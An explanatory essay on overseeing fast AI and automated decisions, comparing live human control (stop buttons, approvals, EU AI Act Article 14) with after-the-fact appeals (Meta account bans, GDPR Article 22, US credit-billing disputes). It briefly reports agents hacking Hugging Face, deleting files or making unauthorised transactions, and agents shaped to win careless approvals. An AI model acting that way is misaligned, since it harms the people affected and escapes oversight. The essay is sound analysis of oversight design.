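# After-the-fact appeal versus real-time control in the oversight of fast AI

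## What it means to intervene live or to contest afterwards

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people monitor what a software system does and step in when it goes wrong. Banks, public agencies, trading firms and social media companies all use some form of it. Oversight becomes difficult when a system decides faster than a person can follow, or makes too many decisions for staff to review each one. One response is live control, which is oversight that can block, pause or change an automated action before or while it takes effect. Another is contestation, in which the affected person, or someone acting for them, challenges a decision after the system has made it. The affected person is whoever bears the consequences, whether or not they use the system. Some people doubt that either response is enough, and would instead hold the operator (the firm or public body that runs the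 system and answers for it) to account for how the whole system performs.

### A suspension from rule to repair

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta told her it had flagged the accounts for deletion under its fraud and deception rules, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which draws on the New York Times. She appealed. A week later, Meta refused, told her it would permanently delete all her information, and ruled out another review. Meta never told her which post had broken the rules, according to Notebookcheck.

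A decision like this one passes through six points, and the two kinds of oversight can do different things at each.

| Point on the timeline | What live control can do | What contestation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rule set | Staff choose which decisions need approval and where automatic limits sit | Nothing yet, though earlier appeals may have prompted a better rule |
| Decision made | A reviewer can refuse or amend it | Nothing until the affected person learns of it |
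| Effect begins | A supervisor can pause it or cut it short | The affected person receives notice and can appeal |
| Error noticed | Depends on the operator's staff, or their tools, spotting it | The affected person usually spots it |
| Action stopped | Immediate, if the stop mechanism works | Happens when a reviewer suspends or reverses the decision |
| Harm repaired | Out of reach; it can only prevent further harm | Reversal, restoration or compensation |

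Meta sets its rules for disabling accounts long before any particular case arises. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, described the general scheme in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Meta adds strikes to an account for some violations, usually responds to the first with a warning, lets strikes lapse after a year, and disables the account once they reach a threshold. A single grave violation can also get an account disabled. A moderator reviewing one account has no say over the thresholds, which largely determine how many accounts Meta disables.

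The period between a decision and its effect matters most for live control. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), calls it the critical window, because a person can still review the output before it affects anyone. Hanson's case had two such windows. The business stopped overnight, but a week later Meta still spoke of deleting her data as something to come, so people could still have prevented that second effect. A set delay between a decision and its consequences gives both a live reviewer and an appeal a chance to prevent those consequences.

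Hanson knew at once that something was wrong. She tried to stop it by appealing, but the appeal failed. Accounts differ on whether a person or an automated system rejected it. The Next Web describes the appeal as automated, while Notebookcheck reports Meta's position that humans handle such decisions.

Other users did get their accounts back, though by unusual routes. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn, but The Next Web reports that nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. The legal-technology blog eDiscovery Today, in *Meta's Automated AI Moderation Systems Are the Latest to Go Rogue* (2026), adds that staff restored accounts by hand and that Meta had to reassign hundreds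 of employees to moderation. A restored account can also be banned again, as happened to one influencer whom Meta reinstated, banned days later on copyright grounds, and then reinstated once more.

Sometimes the person with the most at stake is someone other than the account holder. The Oversight Board's case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted images of a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta reviewed the threats properly only after the journalist complained to employees she happened to know. The Board agreed with the ban that human reviewers then imposed, but criticised Meta for leaving her exposed for so long. An appeal system that relies on notices to account holders does little for someone in her position, because a platform that overlooks a threat has no decision to notify her of.

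### The basic terms

The examples below are invented, and all imagine a platform that suspends accounts.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person must approve each decision before it takes effect | No account goes dark until a moderator clicks "confirm" |
| Human on the loop | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in | Software suspends accounts while a supervisor follows a live list and can halt it |
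| Hard limit | An automatic block that the person at the screen cannot override | The software will not erase an account's data within 30 days, whatever a moderator orders |
| Soft warning | An alert that the person at the screen can dismiss | A pop-up notes that the account has a million followers, and the moderator clicks past it |
| Circuit breaker | A rule that pauses activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold | All suspensions stop once the hourly count reaches five times the usual figure |
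| Notice | A message that tells the affected person of the decision and, ideally, its grounds | An email identifies the post and the rule it broke |
| Appeal | A request that someone with authority look at the decision again | The account holder explains that hackers wrote the post |
| Redress | What a successful challenge brings, such as reversal, restoration or compensation | The platform restores the account and refunds the advertising that never ran |

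A human reviewer is "in" the loop if a suspension needs their approval, and "on" the loop if it goes ahead unless they stop it. Johann Laux, who studies oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, expects AI agents to move people from in the loop to on it. Agents carry out a series of steps towards a goal, so they may act on their own recommendations, where older tools left that to a person.

An organisation can also drift between live intervention and after-the-fact appeal without changing its formal procedures. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. The EDPS recounts that many passed them along without a proper review because managers' targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy. In practice, a notice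 went out unless somebody made an unusual effort to stop it.

Hard limits and circuit breakers are attractive because they work without anyone watching, but someone has to choose their thresholds in advance and may choose badly.

### Speed and volume are different problems

According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026), one Meta employee told the Guardian that mistakes can happen at a greater scale because automated systems work faster than people. That is true, but the remark combines two problems that have different remedies.

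Speed is a problem when harm happens faster than a person can react. The damage done before anyone can stop it is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time it takes to notice and act. If a faulty trading program sends 100 orders a second and its supervisor needs five seconds to see the fault and press stop, 500 orders will have gone out. Ten more supervisors at the same screen would barely change that number, since each of them also needs about five seconds. A slower program, a delay before orders take effect, or an automatic limit would help.

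Volume is a problem when there are more decisions than reviewers can check. Suppose a platform suspends 100,000 accounts a day and a careful check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take about 2,080 people working full eight-hour shifts. No single case requires a reaction within seconds, so more staff would help. Staff cuts can also cause the shortage. A Meta employee described "skeleton teams", some of them cut by half or two-thirds. Halving the number of reviewers reduces the time available per case as much as doubling the number of decisions.

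Better accuracy may not solve the volume problem, because the number of decisions can grow too. Meta says its newer tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff in its own tests. If that is a rate per decision, a platform that uses the tools to make 15% more decisions will make about as many mistakes as it did with human staff, and more if the number grows further.

An operator that cannot check every decision can check a sample. The European Data Protection Supervisor treats this as workable but limited, because reviewers see the sampled decisions only after they have taken effect, and errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. Contestation also selects cases for review, but the affected people choose them. This takes little effort from the operator and draws attention to decisions that someone thinks are wrong, but it misses people who do not know about the decision or lack the energy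 to fight it.

Hanson's suspension was mostly a volume problem. It didn't need a decision within seconds, and a competent reviewer with half an hour could presumably have sorted it out during the week her appeal was pending. But what counts as fast depends on the harm. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that Meta's platforms restricted Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the No Kings protest coalition and a Florida Senate candidate in autumn 2026, and that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. A one-week appeal is quick for a court but useless to a candidate five days from an election, so an ordinary backlog can turn a volume problem into a speed problem.

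AI agents can create problems of scale and speed at once, since an operator may run many copies and each may take several steps before anyone looks. Laux argues that no one can meaningfully monitor agents at that pace without technical tools that flag possible trouble, which leaves the overseer relying on more technology to monitor the agents.

### Who starts the check, and what it takes

Live control starts with the operator, whose staff examine an action while it is still under way, often with incomplete information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what these overseers need. Relevant signals have to reach them in time, and they have to notice the signals and read them correctly. They then need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an available intervention that addresses the risk. All of these requirements must be met, so a supervisor who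 sees a fault but lacks permission to halt the system cannot intervene. The affected person plays no part in this process and may not know it is happening.

In contestation, the affected person has to start the process. The reviewer examines a finished case, usually with more time and sometimes with facts the operator never had. In the case of Rodney's accounts, a moderator watching the screen might have seen only forbidden material on her page, and she was the one who could explain that she had lost control of it.

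To contest a decision afterwards, a person needs notice, reasons and a reviewer with the power to reverse it. Hanson's notice cited a rule but did not identify a post, so she had almost nothing to answer. In June 2026 the Oversight Board set out principles that address this gap, under which platforms should give detailed reasons, disclose what part automation played, let users argue their case in writing, and prioritise human review in edge cases. More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission, and many came from people who said they had received no explanation or could not appeal at all. People with a grievance are the most likely to write in, so the comments show that these failures occur but not how often. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a legal right to contest certain automated decisions.

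### Real-time, retrospective and continuous oversight

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight by when it happens. Real-time oversight monitors an action and intervenes while it is under way. Retrospective oversight reviews actions afterwards. Continuous oversight monitors the system as a whole for as long as it runs.

Live control here means roughly the same as real-time oversight, but it also includes hard limits, which need nobody watching. Retrospective oversight is broader than contestation. It includes an audit team reading last month's suspension logs, even though no affected person asked for the audit and the team may never reopen an individual case. Continuous oversight detects patterns that neither a live reviewer nor an appeal reviewer is well placed to see, such as a rising rate of wrongful suspensions in one language. Gaube and colleagues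 describe a similar "systemic" layer, in which people watch aggregate results over days or weeks and then retrain the system or redesign the task. On the suspension timeline, that work returns to the stage where the rule is set.

How much to rely on live intervention or later appeal depends partly on whether anyone can undo the action. Nannini and colleagues argue that retrospective oversight alone is not enough for irreversible actions, such as an agent's emails to third parties or changes to a live database, if their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In such cases they call for confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, an undo function where feasible, and adjustable limits on what the agent may do alone. This is an interpretation of what Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires for human oversight of high-risk systems. It does not establish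 that the people answering the prompts will catch the errors.

### Where the evidence comes from

Three fields have dealt with these problems for long enough to have a record. Algorithmic trading shows the problem of speed most clearly. Programs have placed orders in fractions of a second for many years, their failures can be measured in money, and American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Content moderation has the most extreme volume, and large platforms have run automated removal alongside mass appeals for years. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies treat individuals, is much older than either. Long before computers were involved, courts were asking what notice and hearing a state owes someone before it stops a benefit or withdraws a licence.

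AI agents have no comparable record, so much of what anyone can say about overseeing them is inferred from these older fields. These inferences are weakest where agents differ most from an order on an exchange or a post on a platform. The main difference is that a single agent task may involve a sequence of dozens of different actions, some easy to reverse and others impossible to reverse.

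## The case for live human control

Live human control can prevent harms that an appeal cannot undo. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents may silently delete files, leak sensitive information or carry out unauthorised financial transactions. Once a stranger has read someone's medical file, an appeal can bring an apology and perhaps some money, but it cannot make the file private again. A person overseeing the agent in real time can stop it before it sends the file.

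Mitchell and colleagues doubt that operators can find such failures by testing before release. Developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. An agent that picks one of ten actions at each of twelve steps has a trillion possible paths. A tester can estimate the overall failure rate from a sample, but a disaster that occurs once in 100,000 runs has only about a 1% chance of turning up in a test of 1,000 runs. Testing multi-step behaviour also costs far more than testing a system that gives a single answer, and checking only the finished output will miss errors. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a person has to assess an agent's actions as the agent carries them out.

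A later remedy also leaves the affected person to bear the loss in the meantime. Camille Hanson would have lost a week's business even if Meta had granted her appeal. Similarly, suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly stops a claimant's payments, and a reviewer restores them six weeks later with full arrears. By then the claimant may have missed the rent or borrowed at high interest. If a caseworker has to approve the stop first, the agency keeps paying while it checks, so the agency bears the cost of the delay.

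### Keeping the authority to stop

Another argument for live control is that people keep the final say over what a system does only if they can stop it. This holds even if the system usually decides well, and the argument does not depend on how many errors live control catches.

Microsoft has made this argument about its own products. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide the models it develops from 2027 onwards (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The code would require Microsoft's AI never to resist correction or shutdown (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, said the company would use the code in training after six weeks of public comment. About 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for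 sharing AI models, that July, and Suleyman called the incident a warning shot.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, went further in October and demanded that someone with authorisation always be able to halt a model partway through a task, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. He wants companies to treat models as they treat powerful insiders, by limiting their privileges and logging their activity, and to keep the controls outside the model. He also thinks whoever supplies the intelligence should not hold authority over it.

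The code relies on training a model to accept shutdown, so it is only as reliable as that training. Nadella's brake is an outside control, such as cutting off the model's access to a payment system. It should work whether or not the model accepts shutdown, which makes it the more reliable proposal. But both are statements of principle from a company that sells AI, and neither is evidence that staff would use the brake in time. The authorised person also works for the operator, and a claimant whose benefits have stopped has no access to the brake.

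### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has put a version of this demand into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which are either products or safety components that fall under certain EU safety rules, or systems intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that manages someone's files, and can delete them all, may therefore fall outside Article 14.

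The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 14 sets out what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". One example of a high-risk use under the Act is a bank's use of software to decide on loans.

The bank's overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and monitor it for anomalies. For example, a loan officer would need to know that the software is unreliable for people with irregular incomes, and have some way to see that refusals had doubled overnight.

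Overseers must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. This is the weakest element, because an officer who has read about the bias in the provider's manual may still approve the hundredth refusal of the day without checking it.

Article 14 also covers correct interpretation of the output. A score of 70 might mean a 70% chance of repayment, or that the applicant ranks above 70% of other applicants. An officer who confuses the two will make bad decisions even if the software works correctly.

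Article 14 also gives the operator's staff the powers to leave the system unused and to disregard, override or reverse its output. A loan officer, for example, can approve a loan that the software refused. The power to reverse goes beyond live control, because staff may use it after a decision has taken effect. The applicant does not get any of these powers.

Finally, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This is simple for loan software, because applications can wait, but harder for an agent that has taken money out of one account and not yet paid it into another. Stopping that agent immediately could leave the customer worse off than letting it finish.

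The operator, which the Act calls the deployer, has lighter duties. It must assign oversight to competent people with the training and authority to act, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it when risks to health, safety or fundamental rights arise. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these duties do not clearly oblige the operator to carry out the provider's oversight measures. A court might read the duty to follow instructions more broadly. But if Gardhouse and colleagues are right, a provider could build an excellent stop mechanism and the operator could lawfully put nobody in charge of using it as the provider intended.

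The Act's obligations for high-risk systems, including Article 14, do not apply yet. The Council of the EU gave final approval on 29 June 2026 to changes that set their start date at 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the postponement largely to delays in the technical standards meant to explain how to comply. There is therefore no enforcement record by which to judge whether Article 14 makes oversight work.

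### How agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues support oversight during execution, but they say that "oversight degrades the overseer", by which they mean that the way companies now build agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

Live oversight is hard partly because the person overseeing an agent is often also its user, trying to get their own work done while judging whether each step is accurate and safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its tool use faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. People who receive enough of these requests stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue.

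The longer-term problem is that operators lose skill. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, since the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is for a rare emergency. Mitchell and colleagues see early signs of this among software developers. Even experienced developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

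Training could make matters worse, because developers often use people's approvals as a signal of success when they train and evaluate agents. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that produce confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which are even easier to approve without thought. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it in a deployed agent.

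The evidence cited for live control is uneven. Research on automation bias and lost vigilance goes back decades, but much of the cited evidence on agents consists of developers' own accounts of boredom and distraction. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from supervising an agent. The argument is strong enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an approval button amounts to oversight, but it does not establish how quickly or how far overseers decline.

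Mitchell and colleagues dispute some people's expectation that the problem will fade as users get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. That is a good reason to expect slower learning, though it doesn't rule learning out. They also argue that agents are improving faster than people can adapt, which may matter more.

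### The changes they ask for

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the abilities of the agent. Some of their proposals deliberately slow people down. An overseer might have to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before approving a high-stakes step. The agent would wait for explicit verification before taking a consequential course of action.

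Other proposals reserve the overseer's attention for the decisions that need it. Software can check whatever requires no judgement. An agent can also finish a group of related changes and present them together, so that the overseer sees how they fit. Grouping suits unreleased code, but it would suit a batch of emails only if the agent held them all until someone had approved them.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations using agents enforce breaks, rotate overseers between tasks and have them regularly practise doing the job without AI. They also want organisations to separate overseers from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved, and to drop targets that reward volume over scrutiny. Australia's Robodebt scheme had such targets.

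An organisation can test whether overseers are still paying attention by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many they catch. It can also look for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. Planted errors seem worth the risk because they directly test whether an overseer notices mistakes. Review times are easier to misread, since a reviewer may get faster with practice.

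Nobody has yet shown that these measures work together on real agents, and Mitchell and colleagues call for research to find out. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI, so a developer that adds friction may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### When the stop switch fails

The main objection is that live control may fail even with an alert and well-trained overseer. Gardhouse and colleagues note that agents can operate at superhuman speed and scale, and can interact with other agents and their own subagents. They think Article 14 assumes that people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

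They also doubt the usual emergency tools. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so somebody has to foresee and specify those events. An agent in a novel situation may do damage that matches none of them. A rollback returns a system to an earlier condition, but there may be no safe state to return to once an agent has taken irreversible actions.

Nobody can list every possible failure, which is a reason for live control but also a problem for kill switches, especially those triggered automatically. A person with a manual stop button can respond to a failure no one foresaw, but only if they notice it and act in time, which staff at the trading firm Knight Capital failed to do in 2012. When agents interact, even a prompt stop may be incomplete, because other agents may already be acting on what the stopped agent sent them.

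Gardhouse and colleagues add that oversight is expensive and can defeat the purpose of an agent, which is to work by itself. A company that has to approve all 200 steps of a task gains little from replacing the employee who used to do it.

The best reply is to limit an agent's autonomy to what people can supervise. Mitchell and colleagues propose "bounded autonomy specifications", which set out what an agent may do alone and what needs approval. An agent might read documents and draft payments freely but need a person's approval to send money.

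A rough calculation shows why this is better than approving everything. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *H* the harm that no later remedy could repair, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and *c* the cost of the check, including the delay. The check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong payment does $50,000 of irreparable harm, an alert reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each check costs $5. The check then prevents $40 of expected harm, eight times its cost. For a routine step that could do only $10 of harm, the same check prevents less than a cent of expected harm. Checking routine steps also tires the reviewer. If fatigue cuts the catch rate on payments to 5%, a payment check prevents only $2.50 of expected harm and is no longer worth making. Whether a check is worth making therefore depends heavily on the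 catch rate, *d*, which experiments on human reviewers show can be far below 1.

Limits of this kind give up some of the benefit of autonomy, and their defenders should admit it. An agent may have to wait overnight for someone to approve a payment, for example. When people cannot reverse an action, the delay is often justified. If an action is too fast for anyone to supervise and its harm cannot be repaired, the argument implies that the agent should not take it.

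Limits on single actions can miss harm that comes from combining them. An agent allowed to read a confidential file and post public summaries of its work could leak the file by including its contents in a summary. The operator also has a commercial reason to loosen the limits each time the agent performs well, even when a long run of success has caused overseers to lose the habit of checking.

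## The case for contesting decisions afterwards

Contestation requires far less staff time than live control, because staff re-examine only the decisions that someone disputes. For example, the platform that suspends 100,000 accounts a day would need about 2,080 people to spend ten minutes on each suspension. If 5% of its suspensions are wrong, and a fifth of the wrongly suspended users and 1% of the others appeal, the platform would receive 1,950 appeals a day. About 120 reviewers could spend half an hour on each appeal.

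Appeals also concentrate the mistakes. In this example, about half of appeals are justified, while only one suspension in twenty is wrong overall. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every second file has a reason to keep reading closely, whereas a moderator who approves suspensions all day sees mostly correct ones. The drawback is that 4,000 wrongly suspended users never appeal and so get no remedy. How many users this affects in practice depends on how many people appeal, which large platforms have to report under the EU's Digital Services Act.

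### What the affected person adds

Some errors are invisible to anyone who has only the operator's records. In *Contestability*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin describes Barry v. Lyon, in which Michigan had denied people benefits because of false matches with a database, and several of them sued and won. A caseworker who checked the screen again might have seen the same match and denied the benefits again, but the claimants could explain why the match was wrong.

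Software may also ignore factors that the law treats as relevant. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* gives the example of a disability benefit that depends on "medical necessity". A program may assess need from a fixed list of factors, but the legal test is broader than any such list. The paper's recommendations on government systems would therefore let claimants raise relevant factors that the program left out.

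Adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes, according to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*. This is most worrying when the reviewer second-guesses the algorithm using the same information. An appeal can bring new information, which gives more reason to expect an improvement. But the same concern applies when someone appeals only to request a second look, so an operator short of reviewers could reasonably give priority to appeals that contain a new fact or argument.

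People also have an interest in being heard, whatever the result. A driver whose company accuses him of fraud may want to answer the accusation even if his answer will change nothing. A company that refuses to listen treats his account of his own conduct as irrelevant. If this is a good reason for appeals, an automated reply is a poor substitute for a human hearing, even when the reply is accurate, because nobody has listened to him.

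A successful challenge can also help people who never made one. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how six Uber drivers asked the company for their data and for information on how its systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and a rival, Ola, to disclose specified data and explain some of their automated decisions. Other drivers can now cite that judgment. A moderator who quietly corrects a suspension before it takes effect, or a platform that settles appeals in private, leaves no such ruling to cite, so this benefit depends on a court or on published reasons.

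### Kaminski and Urban's right to contest

Kaminski and Urban (2021), two American law professors, use these considerations in *The Right to Contest AI* to argue for a legal right to contest AI decisions. They are responding to US proposals that rely mainly on system-wide measures, such as audits and impact assessments. They would keep those measures and add an individual right modelled on due process, the principle that a government must follow a fair procedure when it takes something from a person.

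Kaminski and Urban's reasons are largely those lawyers have long given for due process. A challenge can correct a mistake in an individual case, which an audit of averages cannot do. A system that is right 98% of the time is still wrong about one person in fifty. An operator that has to justify its decisions is less free to make arbitrary ones, and outsiders can more easily see whether it treats similar people alike. Letting people challenge a decision and get an answer also respects their dignity and gives them more reason to accept the system. Kaminski and Urban think these reasons apply to private companies too, since companies now make many of the decisions that matter most to people, such as hiring. They also warn that automation bias can prejudice a reviewer against anyone who challenges the machine's decision.

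They then ask what form the right should take, and classify existing procedures along two axes. One axis runs from rules to standards. Under a contestation rule, legislators or regulators settle the details in advance, such as what notice the operator must give, how long people have to complain and how soon they must get an answer. A contestation standard gives people a right to contest but leaves the procedure to whoever applies the standard later, which may be a company.

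The other axis is whether the right is procedural or substantive. A procedural right lets people challenge a decision but does not set particular grounds for the challenge. A substantive right also sets those grounds, so the law defines what would make the decision wrong. Combining the axes gives four types, and Kaminski and Urban illustrate each with an existing procedure.

| | Mainly procedure | Procedure and substantive right |
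|---|---|---|
| Rule | US copyright notice-and-takedown | US Fair Credit Billing Act |
| Standard | GDPR right to contest automated decisions | EU right to be forgotten |

Copyright notice-and-takedown comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A copyright holder notifies a platform that a post infringes their rights, and the platform removes it promptly to keep its protection from liability. The person who posted it can send a counter-notice. The platform then restores the post after 10 to 14 working days, unless the copyright holder sues. Each step is clear, and the platform never has to decide who is right. But the post comes down first, so a false claim can keep it offline for weeks. The counter-notice also requires a statement under penalty of perjury and consent to a court's jurisdiction, which may deter people with a good case.

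The right to be forgotten lets people ask a search engine to remove certain results for their name, for instance because the information is no longer relevant. The law supplies the grounds for removal, but the search engine, a private company, designs much of the procedure and has to weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in finding the page. The page's publisher may have little say.

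The GDPR's right to contest is the least detailed. Article 22 doesn't set out how a challenge should proceed or when it should succeed. The right can therefore cover both a loan refusal and a driver's dismissal, but it leaves operators to design the procedure for challenging their own decisions. The Fair Credit Billing Act specifies both the procedure and the grounds for a successful challenge, and it shows how useful a detailed rule can be for resolving large numbers of small disputes.

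### One credit-card dispute, step by step

Suppose a cardholder's February statement shows $220 of ordinary purchases and $480 for a desk that never arrived. Her card is billed by calendar month. The Act sets a timetable for her and the card issuer.

| Date | Step | Who holds the $480 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The issuer sends the statement | The issuer has paid the shop, and the cardholder has not yet paid the issuer |
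| 20 March | The issuer receives her written notice of the error | The cardholder |
| 26 March | The bill falls due and she pays $220 | The cardholder |
| 19 April | Last day for the issuer to acknowledge her notice | The cardholder |
| 31 May | Last day for the issuer to resolve the dispute | The cardholder keeps it if she wins and owes it if she loses |

She has until 30 April, 60 days from the statement, to send her notice. Quavo's *Regulation Z, Plainly Explained* notes that she may lose the Act's protections if she writes later. Under *15 USC 1666*, she has to state the amount, say that she thinks it is an error and explain why. Asking only for a receipt does not start the procedure, according to the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator.

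The issuer then has 30 days to acknowledge the notice, unless it resolves the dispute sooner. It must resolve it within two complete billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. In this case the cycles end on 31 May, before the 90 days run out on 18 June.

The most important protection is that, until the dispute is resolved, the cardholder need not pay the disputed $480 and the issuer may not try to collect it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). The issuer therefore bears the cost of delay, which gives it a reason to resolve the dispute. The issuer may be able to recover the payment from the shop through the card network, in which case the shop waits for the money instead.

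If the issuer agrees there was an error, it removes the $480 and any related charges. If it disagrees, it has to explain why and supply documents on request. Before rejecting a claim of non-delivery, it must make a reasonable investigation and find that the shop delivered or sent the desk as agreed. If the desk had arrived but was faulty, the cardholder might instead use a separate provision of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), which lets her raise an unresolved complaint about goods against the issuer and withhold payment.

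Several features make this workable for large numbers of disputes. The law defines what counts as a billing error, and the CFPB lets an issuer correct an alleged error without investigating it, so the issuer doesn't have to use an hour of staff time on a $12 charge. The Act focuses on the issuer's procedure, and breaches can lead to civil liability (Law360, 2024). It is much easier for a cardholder to show that the issuer missed a deadline than that it reasoned badly.

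This approach works best for money, because a refund restores almost exactly what the person lost. Letting people keep the benefit while they appeal also invites false claims, which card issuers and shops can absorb as a cost of business. A platform that kept every suspended account open during an appeal would protect Camille Hanson's business, but it would also leave real fraudsters free to find new victims.

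### The law in the EU

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An operator may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the operator relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

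Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on the meaning of "solely". Four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Turki reports that, for three of them, the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. An operator cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee merely approve the system's decision.

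It also cannot easily avoid the Article by dividing the work between companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when deciding on loans. In 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this applies where another company "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract. Without the ruling, the agency could have said that it made no decision, and the bank could have said that a person made the decision.

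The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with explanations of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The information that the credit agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. Because this did not explain the poor rating, she could hardly contest it.

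The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, because without one they cannot use their right to contest the decision. Handing over an algorithm or a list of every computational step is not enough, since few people could understand it. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's summary of the ruling, adds that it may be appropriate to tell people how different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might tell the woman she would have passed with two more years at the same address. An operator that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

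These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which includes amendments to the GDPR. Under its version of Article 22, an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The Council, which represents the member states, at first dropped the rewrite of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By May 2026 the Council's draft again contained a rewrite, but Barczentewicz (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the point about necessity had moved to a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation.

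The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) stresses that this does not make it law. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February. Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an operator bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. It covers people whom the decision affects significantly and, in their view, adversely. They can ask the operator for the main elements of the decision and for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role, as quoted in tianpan.co's *The Contestability Gap* (2026). Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply when a person made the final decision. But it gives no right to a new decision, so someone who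 learns that the software misread her income still needs another law, or a willing operator, to get the decision corrected.

It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 of the AI Act before 2 December 2027. The article is separate from the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. But Article 86 depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the obligations for the listed high-risk uses until December 2027.

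### The UK's 2025 reform

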